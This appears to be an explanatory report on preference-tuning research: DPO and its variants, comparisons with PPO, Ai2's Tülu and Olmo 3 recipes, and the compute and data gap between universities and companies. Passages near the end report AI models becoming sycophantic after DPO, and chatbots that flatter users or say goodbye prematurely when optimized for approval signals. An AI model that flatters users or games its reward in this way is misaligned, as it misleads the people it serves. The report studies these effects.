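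A few researchers explain how data shaped their studies. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of open preference datasets, uses DPO throughout, partly because so many open datasets come in the form DPO needs. Gao's team cited the cost of human labels, and Jin's team cited the lack of open conversations about mathematics. Each reason explains the design of one paper, and extending it to a whole field takes inference because researchers seldom list the projects they had to give up.

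### Why loss functions multiplied

In 2024, a doctoral student working on preference tuning could download Llama 3 8B for free, get preference pairs from UltraFeedback, and run AlpacaEval 2 cheaply. The student typically couldn't pay people to judge the model's new answers or try it on live users. A new loss function was easier to study, because it took only a few lines of code and earlier papers had published scores for the same models and data.

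That set-up is still common. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a modified DPO loss and tests it on open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Its datasets include UltraFeedback, and its benchmarks include AlpacaEval 2 and the first version of Arena-Hard, with a 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

According to Interconnects, Hugging Face's popular training library TRL offered seven loss functions for DPO alone by mid-2024. An earlier Latent Space podcast episode, *RLHF 201*, called DPO the "GPU Poor" version of RLHF and predicted many more variants because it was so easy to use. Lambert's textbook recommends DPO-style losses to beginners for the same reason.

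Ease of computing and lack of data are separate explanations, but both favour the same kind of paper. Lambert suggests another explanation in Interconnects, that new fields tend to spread out before they advance because many people are joining and making their first contribution. A new loss function suits a first paper well. How much each cause contributed can't be determined from the papers alone.

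Working from a fixed dataset also makes it easy to forget how the data was collected. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that most methods assume large human-annotated datasets are readily available and overlook the cost of acquiring them.

### What the variants change

The variants are easiest to compare using Δ, the difference between the two logarithms in the DPO loss. Δ measures how much more the chosen answer's log-probability has risen during training than the rejected answer's. The DPO loss is then −log σ(βΔ), which keeps falling as Δ grows, so training can always reduce the loss by widening this gap.

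IPO (identity preference optimization) sets a target for the gap:

loss = (Δ − 1/(2β))²

With β at 0.1, the target gap is 5. The loss falls to zero at that gap and rises again if the gap grows further. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes this as a remedy for DPO's tendency to overfit when preferences are deterministic, meaning that one answer always wins. Pairs in a public file often look deterministic because each pair records only one verdict.

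SimPO (simple preference optimization) drops the starting model from the formula:

loss = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ )

Here |y_w| and |y_l| are the lengths of the answers in tokens, so the loss compares average probabilities per token and a long answer gets no automatic advantage or penalty. The margin γ is the amount by which the chosen answer should lead. Training normally needs less memory because it doesn't have to run a second copy of the model.

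ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) also works without the starting model, and it merges supervised fine-tuning with preference tuning. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) gives the loss as

loss = −log p(y_w | x) − λ log σ( log( o(y_w | x) / o(y_l | x) ) )

The first term trains the model to write the chosen answer, as in supervised fine-tuning. The second raises the odds of the chosen answer relative to those of the rejected one. An answer with probability p has odds o = p/(1 − p). The weight λ balances the two terms.

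KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) changes the data requirement most, because it needs single answers marked good or bad. It can also weight the two kinds of mark differently, an idea from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people treat gains and losses. *KTO* (2024) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Llama model tuned this way could match or beat its DPO counterpart with only one good answer for every ten bad ones. KTO would suit thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which universities mostly don't have.

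The variants differ in how many settings a researcher has to choose. *SimPER* (2025) lists one for DPO, β, and two for SimPO, β and γ. This can skew comparisons, because a team that tunes its own method carefully and leaves the others at their defaults can get the best results even if its method is no better.

### Comparing the methods on equal terms

Papers that introduce a method usually report that it outperforms the alternatives. *SimPO* (2024) claims that its method consistently outperforms existing approaches. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that its method scored about six points above every baseline on Llama 3 8B, and that many earlier variants, including KTO, failed to beat plain DPO.

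*PORT* (2024) tuned each method extensively and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 58.9% with DPO, 56.4% with IPO, 55.4% with ORPO and 54.6% with KTO. The test has 1,319 questions, so the gap between DPO and IPO could easily be due to chance. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) ran several variants on four versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found no overall winner, since different methods led on different benchmarks.

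In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) at Ai2 and the University of Washington separated the effect of the algorithm from that of the data. They started from Tülu 2 13B, which averaged 56.8 across six benchmark categories after supervised fine-tuning, and trained it with DPO and with PPO on the same judgements from each of five datasets.

| Dataset | Average after DPO | Average after PPO |
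|---|---|---|
| Arena votes (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO in every comparison, by 0.7 points on average. Changing the dataset moved DPO's average by 6.3 points, about nine times as much. Training on the Arena votes made the model worse with either algorithm.

PPO's lead also depends on the metric. It averaged 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, so a paper that reported only that benchmark would have made the algorithm look much more important. PPO lost 2.5 points on truthfulness. Lambert, a co-author, wrote in Interconnects that people in industry had told him off the record that PPO beat DPO by "well more than 5% on average". The team couldn't find a gap that large, but the companies had their own data and hadn't said which tests they were using.

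In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) gave 17 algorithms the same computing budget. They tried three values for each of three settings per algorithm, for a total of more than 3,500 training runs. The best performers were DPO, IPO, the reinforcement learning methods REINFORCE and GRPO, and best-of-n training, which teaches the model to imitate the highest-scoring of several answers. PPO was not in the top group.

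The apparent conflict with Ivison's result may come from Spangher's version of DPO, which collected new preferences during training, removing one of the main differences between DPO and PPO. The study also used a small Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. With only 200 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points, before counting mistakes by the judge, which was right only about 70% of the time. The study is therefore better evidence of which methods are weak than of how the strong ones rank.

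Six of the seven people who wrote the paper worked at Google Research, part of a company with many users. But they used two public datasets, HH-RLHF and OpenAI's judgements of Reddit summaries, and studied the question those datasets were suited to. This is weak evidence that the available data influence the choice of question more than the employer does.

### Did any of 19 variants beat DPO?

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), a single-author paper, is the broadest test of DPO's variants. Li tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with DPO and 19 alternatives, five times each, using preference pairs drawn from the model's own attempts at GSM8K problems. After correction for multiple comparisons, no alternative was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse.

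Li concludes that the choice of loss makes a difference of about one percentage point and that people can safely use ordinary DPO. The recommendation is reasonable, but the experiment was too small to support the one-point figure. ORPO averaged 53.9% and DPO 49.8%, a gap of about four points. DPO's results varied so much between runs that a variant would have needed a lead of roughly six points to pass the corrected test, so the test would probably have missed a real improvement of three or four points.

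Li found that a software fault had fed the training data in the same order on every run, and repeated the main comparisons after fixing it. Even so, 12 of the 20 methods in the larger comparison ended with identical training losses in all five runs, so those runs may not have been independent.

SimPO's poor result may partly reflect Li's settings, a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5. To clear the margin with these settings, the chosen answer's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected answer's by 5, which means its tokens must be about 150 times as likely on average. The SimPO paper notes that β can work better at values as high as 10, where the same γ requires tokens to be only about 5% more likely.

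With the same settings, though, SimPO came first at 7 billion parameters, with 85.8% on GSM8K against 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for supervised fine-tuning. Much of its lead came from formatting, because the main score counts an answer only if it appears in the expected form, and SimPO's model was unusually good at this. Under a looser rule for finding the answer, Li's figures work out to about 81% for SimPO and 80% for supervised fine-tuning.

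There is good evidence that data matter more than the loss, mostly from Ivison's experiment, but much weaker evidence that the loss hardly matters. Li and *PORT* also tested preference tuning on mathematics, where a program can check the answers exactly. That made the comparisons cleaner, but the results are little help in judging whether one loss produces clearer explanations or a kinder tone, which are the kind of qualities preference tuning is meant to improve.

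### What companies write about

Thomas Scialom, the Llama 3 alignment lead, described on the podcast Latent Space how Meta came to favour preferences over written answers. For Llama 2, he had an annotation budget of millions of dollars and first planned to buy 100,000 more written answers and only a few preference comparisons. A few weeks later, an evaluation showed that the model's answers were usually better than the annotators', so paying for more written answers would have taught the model the annotators' mistakes. For Llama 3, Meta used almost no human-written answers and generated the first training examples with Llama 2.

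His best-known remark from that interview is "So 100% to RLHF". Interconnects reported it as the share of his alignment data budget that he would spend on preferences. He had been asked how much of the improvement he credited to preference annotation compared with supervised annotation, and how he prioritized them, so Interconnects' reading is fair but a little more definite than his answer. He also allowed an exception for coding prompts where both answers were bad, in which case Meta asked the annotator to correct the better one.

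Scialom could learn this because he had the money to buy both kinds of data and compare them. A university with one public dataset of each kind couldn't easily have run the same test on its own model.

Most of the Llama 3.1 report is about curating data, according to Interconnects. Meta used a simple training loop in which it picked the best of several answers, fine-tuned on those, and then ran DPO. A member of the team said this recipe performed best and let people work separately on coding, mathematics and other subjects, then feed their data into the same loop. Universities rarely have to coordinate work in this way. Lambert observed that academics were meanwhile studying "online" versions of DPO, with much less attention to the data between rounds.

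Larger pipelines also raise questions that a paper on one training stage can miss. Apple found that the best model after supervised fine-tuning did not necessarily become the best after RLHF. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, report the same pattern from work on open models, where one fine-tuning mixture scored lower than another before DPO but much higher after it. They say research treats preference tuning as "a single, standalone unit of study", but in practice it is one part of a pipeline whose other parts keep changing. Most papers on loss functions begin with a fixed starting model, so their experiments would not reveal this pattern.

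The papers from Meta and the post-mortem from OpenAI cover the problems of serving live users in more depth, such as combining several rewards, controlling a chatbot's personality and deciding whether to launch a new version. Access to user data made this research possible, but the companies would have had a commercial reason to pursue it anyway, because a company loses customers if its chatbot becomes irritating.

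Published work may also give a distorted view of industrial research. The off-the-record claims about PPO suggest that companies had run comparisons they didn't publish. Several companies have also released algorithms, including Apple's MDLOO, NVIDIA's RPO (a version of DPO that takes account of reward scores) and DeepSeek's GRPO. Companies study algorithms as well as data, and they have more opportunity than universities to study both.

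### The move to verifiable rewards

Since 2025, much of the work on open models has moved from preferences to verifiable rewards. A program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one, or runs tests on the code it writes. The result serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, so the developer needs no annotators, users or reward model. The same kind of check can then measure whether training worked, without an LLM judge.

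Research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards looks like the kind that a group without user data would choose. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives a rough timeline in which DPO dominated open models in 2024, verifiable rewards and more complicated recipes followed in 2025, and training for agents followed in 2026. Ai2's Tülu 3 named the verifiable-rewards method, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made it popular with its R1 model.

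Academic groups also lacked fresh human judgements in 2023 and 2024, when they produced DPO variants. Because that shortage hardly changed, it can't explain why they moved when they did. The more obvious cause is that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 showed large gains in reasoning. OpenAI reported that o1's performance kept rising with the logarithm of the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, so each doubling brought the same improvement. Preference tuning had offered nothing comparable on mathematics. In Ivison's experiments, it barely affected knowledge and had its largest effects on truthfulness and following instructions.

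Companies with plenty of user data made the same move, and OpenAI was among the first, so a lack of user data was probably not the main reason for switching. Lambert says human preferences haven't gone away, but now evolve more slowly and "out of the central gaze of the industry".

The data gap probably still affected how easily academic groups could follow. A university can download mathematics problems with answers, but it can't collect preference data from a company's users. No study has measured the size of this effect. Researchers could estimate it by comparing academic teams that have access to a company's preference data with similar teams that don't. If both groups moved to verifiable rewards at the same rate, the data gap would explain little.

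Training with verifiable rewards still takes money. Ai2's long training run for Olmo 3.1 took about 28 days on 224 GPUs, or 150,000 GPU-hours. At Li's assumed rate of $3 an hour, that is roughly $450,000, nearly as much as Lambert's example of a small annotation contract. By contrast, Li's whole study of about 240 runs cost around $705. A small group can still do useful experiments with verifiable rewards, but it may be unable to test whether the results hold at scale.

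Tasks that a program can mark do not cover the questions that preference tuning was meant for, such as which of two explanations is clearer (Lambert's example). As researchers move towards these tasks, they have less reason to study those questions.

### Academic methods and metrics in companies

DPO is the clearest example of work that crosses between the two sides. A mostly Stanford team developed it, and Latent Space's hosts named Mistral, Intel and the StableLM Zephyr model among its early users. Meta then used it in the Llama 3 pipeline. Its simplicity attracted universities and also suited a large company with many teams. Research done under tight constraints can therefore be useful to people who don't share them, though Meta ran DPO in repeated rounds on its own new data.

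Academic metrics have also spread to companies. Lambert reports that Apple, Google, Databricks, Perplexity, NVIDIA and Cohere are confirmed users of RewardBench, a reward model test he helped create. He had also heard that companies mostly judge reward models by their agreement with human judgements from the same domains as the training data. Companies could use RewardBench as a convenient extra check, while many academic groups had no better test.

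Public leaderboards also influence companies' work, even when the companies have millions of users to test on. Scialom cited an early Llama 3 model's Arena ranking, close to GPT-4's, as a sign that Meta had improved on Llama 2 across many subjects. Meta later submitted a version of Llama 4 customized for human preference to Arena. User data was a better guide to what Meta's users wanted, but the company can advertise a leaderboard ranking.

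### Questions outside the product

Academic groups may be better placed to ask whose preferences a model learns, since the answer could embarrass a company. For example, when Ivison and colleagues compared datasets, DPO on Arena votes from 2024 lowered Tülu 2's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, whereas DPO on HH-RLHF raised it to 93.1. The starting model and algorithm were the same, so the model had learned different standards from different judges and conversations.

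They suggest that Arena's volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. Alternatively, visitors testing a model's limits may have voted against refusals, and training may have turned this into a general willingness to comply. Researchers could separate these two explanations without new data by removing the pairs in which one model refused and training again. The algorithm also mattered. With the 2023 votes, the safety score was 67.3 after DPO and 79.4 after PPO.

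PRISM includes information about its participants, so researchers can study more directly whose preferences count. Companies sometimes publish awkward results, as Meta did about heart reactions and safety.

Whether optimizing for approval harms users is harder for outsiders to study. Universities can raise the question more easily because they don't profit from engagement and can commit, before a study begins, to publishing the results. But they still need users to study, and the most relevant evidence so far, the study of Claude conversations and the ChatGPT research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, relied on companies' users.

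A university could run its own randomized trial by assigning volunteers to one of two copies of an open model, one trained with a reward for approval and the other without it. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in a well-being score would take about 175 people in each group, and detecting a difference of 0.1 would take nearly 1,600. An ordinary research grant could pay for the smaller trial, but that trial could easily miss a harm that appears only after months of use or only in people who are already distressed.

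## What have academic groups replicated, and what remains out of reach?

Replicating an industrial result can mean getting the same algorithm to work, reaching the same benchmark score, repeating a full recipe from data to finished model, or producing the same effect on users. Academic groups have reproduced algorithms and scores, and built complete recipes of their own. They haven't reproduced an effect on a product's users, and more computing power alone wouldn't enable them to do so.

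A model can match a company's model on AlpacaEval 2 after training on completely different data, but matching scores wouldn't show whether anyone would come back to use it.

### OpenAI's summarization method

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, repeated an OpenAI study from 2020 that used RLHF to summarize Reddit posts. The team, from Hugging Face, the Canadian research institute Mila and the Chinese company NetEase, needed no private company data because OpenAI had released about 117,000 posts with human-written summaries, 93,000 human comparisons, its code and a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters.

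The team trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, repeating the training four times at each size with different random seeds. As in OpenAI's study, larger models produced better summaries. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The two larger sizes also beat OpenAI's released model.

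The replication depended on more than 20 implementation details. For example, OpenAI's reward model gives a valid score only at the token that marks the end of a summary, so a summary without that token has no meaningful score. Huang and colleagues inferred from the released code and OpenAI's earlier work that such summaries received a fixed score of −1, which teaches the model to finish its summaries and keep them short. OpenAI's paper also gave the wrong formula for the reward model's starting weights, while the code contained the right one. A team with only the paper could have failed to replicate the results for reasons unrelated to the method.

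The replication also reproduced over-optimization. In two runs with the smallest model, the training objective rose as intended, but GPT-3.5 preferred the model's summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. GPT-3.5's preference alone would be weak evidence, because the smallest reward models agreed with it on only about 40% of comparisons, worse than chance, while matching human choices 63% of the time. But the over-optimization was clear from the outputs, in which the model had started running whole sentences together without spaces.

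OpenAI had people judge its final summaries, but Huang's team used GPT-3.5. The team reproduced the training method and the benefit of larger models, but did not test the finding that people prefer the resulting summaries. It chose summarization partly because summaries are short and easy to judge, which makes summarization an easier test than open-ended chat.

### From Zephyr to Tülu 3

Huang and colleagues cite Hugging Face's Zephyr 7B and Ai2's 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2, both from 2023, as examples of DPO working on larger models. Both teams used UltraFeedback, so they needed no annotators for preference tuning. Tülu 3 followed in 2024 with a much more ambitious recipe.

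*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 made the preference data for the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu. Ai2 collected answers to 271,000 prompts from strong models such as Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. It used GPT-4o to score the answers, which cost about $10,000, turned the scores into pairs much as developers do with UltraFeedback, and then trained with DPO. Some answers came from Tülu's own fine-tuned model, so part of the data was on-policy, but most of the models in the pool were from other developers.

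Tülu 3 8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, so comparing them shows how Ai2's training did against Meta's. Geng and colleagues tested both on the same eight benchmarks, where Tülu averaged 64.5 after DPO and Llama averaged 63.9. Tülu's lead comes entirely from AlpacaEval 2, where it scored 32.8 to Llama's 24.9. Llama averaged slightly higher on the other seven, 69.4 to 69.0.

That is close to a tie, although Lambert estimates that Meta spent at least $10 million on preference data for Llama 3.1, a thousand times what Ai2 paid for GPT-4o's scores. But Ai2's replication wasn't independent, because it started from Meta's base weights. Some of its chosen answers also came from Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model, which Meta had already trained on the judgements it bought. Ai2 therefore got much of the benefit of that spending without collecting the judgements again.

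### Learning from weak answers

Geng's team, from the University of Washington, Ai2 and Carnegie Mellon University, then asked whether Tülu needed such strong teachers. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a pair of weak answers can improve a stronger model if the chosen answer is reliably better than the rejected one. "Delta" is the difference in quality between the two answers.

An initial experiment tested preference tuning on the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct normally averaged about 5.9. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed the average.

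DPO rewards the direction of the difference between the two answers in a pair, so the model can go beyond both. The same experiment shows the danger of this, since the pairs contained no signal that 81 headings were too many.

The second test used answers of different general quality. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, so no chosen answer was better than what it could already write. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Fine-tuning on its own answers alone lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the 3-billion-parameter model's answers lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but these controls suggest it was not a general effect of DPO.

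In the main experiment, the team kept Tülu 3's prompts and its fine-tuned starting model but replaced the preference data. One small model generated every chosen answer, and the next smaller model in the same family generated every rejected one. Nobody compared the answers, because the team assumed the larger model's were better.

| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Tülu's average after DPO |
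|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Mostly much stronger models | 63.0 |

The best of the lower-compute datasets matched the original on an average of 11 benchmarks. Generating its chosen answers took about 6% as much computation, and it needed no GPT-4o scores. When GPT-4o judged the same pairs, it agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave a score of 62.9.

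The models are called "weak" because of their average scores, which hide large differences between subjects. Qwen2.5 3B scored 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, while the Tülu starting model scored 31.2. Tülu's rise to 42.6 on that test could therefore be ordinary learning from a model that is better at mathematics. GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, gives cleaner evidence that a weaker model's answers can improve a stronger one. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 66.2, well below the starting model's 76.0, yet preference pairs built on its answers raised Tülu to 79.8.

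Geng and colleagues also built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen2.5 models. Tülu's results improved as the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers grew, then levelled off once the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Two pairings made Tülu worse. In these, the 72-billion-parameter model's answers were chosen over those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The team suspects that DPO was teaching Tülu to avoid rejected answers that were better than its own.

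The paper also proves that delta learning can work in logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Each classifier points in some direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on α, the cosine of the angle between its direction and the correct one. A student learns to prefer a stronger teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's. It can improve if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) − α_0 · s > 0

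Here α_c is the cosine for the stronger teacher, α_r for the weaker teacher and α_0 for the student. The term s measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's errors. Suppose the cosines are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, so the student is better than both teachers. The first part is 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.128, and the student can still improve as long as s is below about 0.21.

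Unrelated errors are nearly at right angles in a space with many dimensions, so s is usually close to zero. Training also has to stop before the student learns the teachers' mistakes. The proof explains how weak teachers could help, but language models trained on much the same web text probably share more errors than unrelated classifiers do.

### Olmo 3

Tülu 3 still started from Meta's weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that Ai2 trained from scratch, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 released the training data, code and intermediate versions, so Olmo 3 is fully open. The family includes Think models, which write out their reasoning before answering, and Instruct models, which answer directly.

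Both branches use delta learning. For Think, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B generated 200,000 chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B generated the rejected ones. The data for Instruct include 125,000 pairs made the same way and another 125,000 in which GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 open models, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

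None of Think's 200,000 pairs contains an answer written by Olmo, so none of the data at this stage is on-policy. On-policy judgements come in the next stage, reinforcement learning, where Olmo writes new answers throughout training. Programs check its mathematics, code and instruction following. Qwen3 32B scores its general chat answers from 0 to 1; general chat makes up about a fifth of the 105,000 prompts. This gives Ai2 judgements of its current model without annotators or users, provided it accepts a language model's preferences.

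A development version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo Think model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Further fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO with those same answers as the chosen half of each pair raised it to 72.9. This supports the idea that the contrast between chosen and rejected answers matters, but it doesn't test learning from weak teachers, because Qwen3 32B averages 83.2 and is much stronger than Olmo.

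In a separate single-run comparison, reinforcement learning brought the model to 74.1 when it followed DPO and 71.9 when it followed supervised fine-tuning directly.

Ettinger and colleagues describe this use of DPO as a way to improve abilities rather than to match human preferences. In the pairs built by model size, the "preferred" answer is simply the one the larger model wrote. Academic groups have made the DPO stage cheap and effective partly by using it for a different purpose than it serves in consumer chatbots.

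Ai2's 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct model shows what each stage added and how the result compares with two Alibaba models of the same size.

| Test | Olmo after fine-tuning | After DPO | Final Olmo | Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | Qwen3-VL 32B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 84.3 | 95.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 57.5 | 70.2 |
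| IFBench (instructions) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 31.3 | 37.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 85.8 | 88.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (chat) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 67.9 | 84.3 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 81.6 | 85.8 |

Olmo did best on safety and on tasks that a program can check, and fell short on knowledge and chat. DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 27.5 points, but reinforcement learning then lowered it by ten. The Think model's score fell about nine points between DPO and the final 3.1 version, while its mathematics and instruction following improved. A company that saw such a drop could ask its users whether they liked the later model less. Ai2's evaluation suite has no human judges, so it cannot show whether the final Olmo is less pleasant to talk to or only gets lower ratings from GPT-4 Turbo.

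These comparisons are also only with models that anyone can download. They don't place Olmo against the models behind ChatGPT or Claude.

### Reruns by other groups

Outside researchers have already used a fully released recipe. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect whether a text was in a model's training data, reran the DPO stage of Olmo 3 7B Instruct on Ai2's released pairs, with one pass through the data on eight GPUs. *TurnWise* (2026) used the same preference data and settings but added pairs for longer conversations. The size rule chooses a larger model's answers over a smaller one's, and *TurnWise* extended it to model age by choosing GPT-4.1's answers over GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

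*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found a side effect in another rerun. Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the delta learning pairs alone produced more of this agreement than training on the GPT-4.1 pairs alone. The training didn't use thumbs-up ratings from users, so a model can become sycophantic without being trained on users' approval.

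That discovery depended on Ai2's openness, which let outsiders test the model before and after DPO, then retrain it on each half of the data to see which half made things worse. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

### What open recipes still take from companies

Olmo 3 avoided the most obvious dependence, on a company's base weights, but its training still relied on company models. Much of the reasoning used in Think's supervised fine-tuning came from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. GPT-4.1 wrote tests for programming answers. Qwen3 models generated both the preferred and rejected responses in Think's preference pairs, and Qwen3 32B judged chat responses.

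Answers generated by a company's model can carry traces of that company. Ai2 filtered out examples that mentioned other developers, and reasoning that contained many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. Such filters catch only what the team thought to look for, and subtler habits, such as how readily a model agrees, are harder to remove.

Even some of the prompts come from people using commercial models. About 41,000 of Think's 200,000 DPO prompts came from WildChat, whose users came for free access to OpenAI's models. Their interests don't always suit a general chatbot. In a draft set of about 58,000 general chat examples for reinforcement learning, the character Natsuki appeared 1,284 times, so Ai2 limited each character to ten.

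A laboratory can keep a copy of Qwen3's weights and use it indefinitely, but it can use GPT-4.1 as a judge only while OpenAI offers it. Neither model gives the laboratory direct access to human judgements. Whatever Qwen learned from people reaches Olmo through Qwen's answers, and outsiders can't check how much was lost or distorted.

### What computing costs, and who has it

Training Olmo 3 Think 32B from the beginning took about 56 days on 1,024 NVIDIA H100 AI processors. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per processor-hour. This excludes salaries, and it also excludes much of the research because the team developed the training recipe mostly on smaller models.

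Preference tuning was a small part of the total. Everything after the base model took about nine days, and trying several learning rates for DPO took about 18 hours, with 64 processors for each job. The DPO jobs would have used about 18,400 processor-hours, or $37,000, even if they had filled the entire cluster. The cluster was unstable and the team had to repeat work, so the actual figure may be higher.

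Few university researchers have access to a cluster this large. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The 56-day Olmo run would take 39 years on four H100s.

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined papers from leading conferences on language processing. Among the 2025 papers that reported a number of GPUs, 35.9% used one or two and only 11.7% used nine or more. The median computing capacity had risen almost fourteenfold since 2020, to 1,248 trillion operations per second, the rated speed of four A100s, the generation before the H100. These figures are a rough guide because only about half of the 2025 papers reported both the number and type of GPUs, and the sample isn't limited to universities.

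Access to computing power also depends on where a researcher works. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports that institutions there averaged 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users of their research computing systems in 2024. A single large project can occupy dozens of GPUs. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) found that 55 of 64 German universities had their own cluster. But of the 87 academic clusters it identified, ten served only particular research groups, and twelve required outside users to submit a proposal for peer review. In the United States, the most research-intensive universities accounted for about three-quarters of the computing time used on national academic systems between 2014 and 2023.

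### Could a university repeat Meta's heart experiment?

Meta's training on heart reactions can help show what holds universities back, because its computing needs are known. Han and colleagues used 256 H100 GPUs for one to two days to train each version of the chatbot, or about 6,100 to 12,300 GPU-hours.

Ettinger's team assumed $2 per processor-hour in 2025, and Li assumed $3 per GPU-hour in the 2026 comparison of DPO variants. At those rates, one version would cost $12,000 to $37,000, and all three would cost $37,000 to $111,000. These estimates exclude training the reward models and any failed attempts.

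The 85% of researchers with no cloud budget could not afford even $12,000 without a new grant. Yet one version would cost only 2% to 8% of the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a small human annotation contract. Rental prices change, but the longer run would cost as much as the contract only if an H100 rented for more than $40 an hour.

The typical researcher's four GPUs don't have enough memory to train Meta's 70-billion-parameter model in the usual way. Training all the parameters takes about 16 bytes of memory for each, or 1,120 gigabytes in total, and four H100s have 320. A university could afford to train a smaller model with 8 billion parameters, which would need about 128 gigabytes. If the computing time shrank in proportion to the model, training one version would take one to two weeks on four H100s, and renting them would cost roughly $1,400 to $4,200.

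Even if a cloud provider donated all 256 processors, a university would still lack the heart reactions from users that Meta's reward model learned from. Meta used 100,000 of them, drawn from far more traffic than any academic chatbot has had. The training also relied on a separate helpfulness reward model, which had learned from annotators' comparisons much like those Meta bought for Llama 3.

Publishing the heart model would remove the first obstacle. A university could then train an open chatbot on the model's scores and see whether the chatbot also started saying goodbye too early. But the university still couldn't find out whether people left more hearts. Over-optimization can raise the score without raising the number of hearts, and Meta removed the numbers from its chart comparing scores with how often live users left hearts.

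Public data offer a partial substitute. Jin and colleagues found that 1.25% of user messages in WildChat expressed praise or satisfaction. If that share holds across the dataset's 2.64 million exchanges, WildChat contains about 33,000 such messages, a third as many as Meta's hearts. A university could train a model to predict praise, use its predictions as a reward at several weights, and test the resulting chatbots for flattery, premature goodbyes and lost helpfulness. Praise from people who sought out a free research chatbot differs from a heart on Meta AI, but the experiment would show whether the side effects appear with a different signal and model.

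Academic groups have no such substitute for the live test. Even if a research chatbot's visitors left hearts as often as Meta's did, it would have far too little traffic for a test of that size. Academic groups are limited here by their number of users, whom they need first to provide judgements and then to take part in the test.

### What limits each replication

The same question applies to the other industrial results. For each one, the table lists the limit that would still prevent a well-run academic group from replicating it, even if the group had everything else it needed.

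| Result to replicate | What outsiders have | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summarization training | Data, code and a trained model | None for the training; human judges for the final test |
| DPO stage of Olmo 3 7B | Data, code and intermediate models | None |
| Olmo 3 32B from the beginning | The same | Computing |
| Meta's rounds of human comparisons for Llama 3.1 | Model weights and a report | Judgements |
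| PPO's large advantage inside companies | Off-the-record claims | Disclosure |
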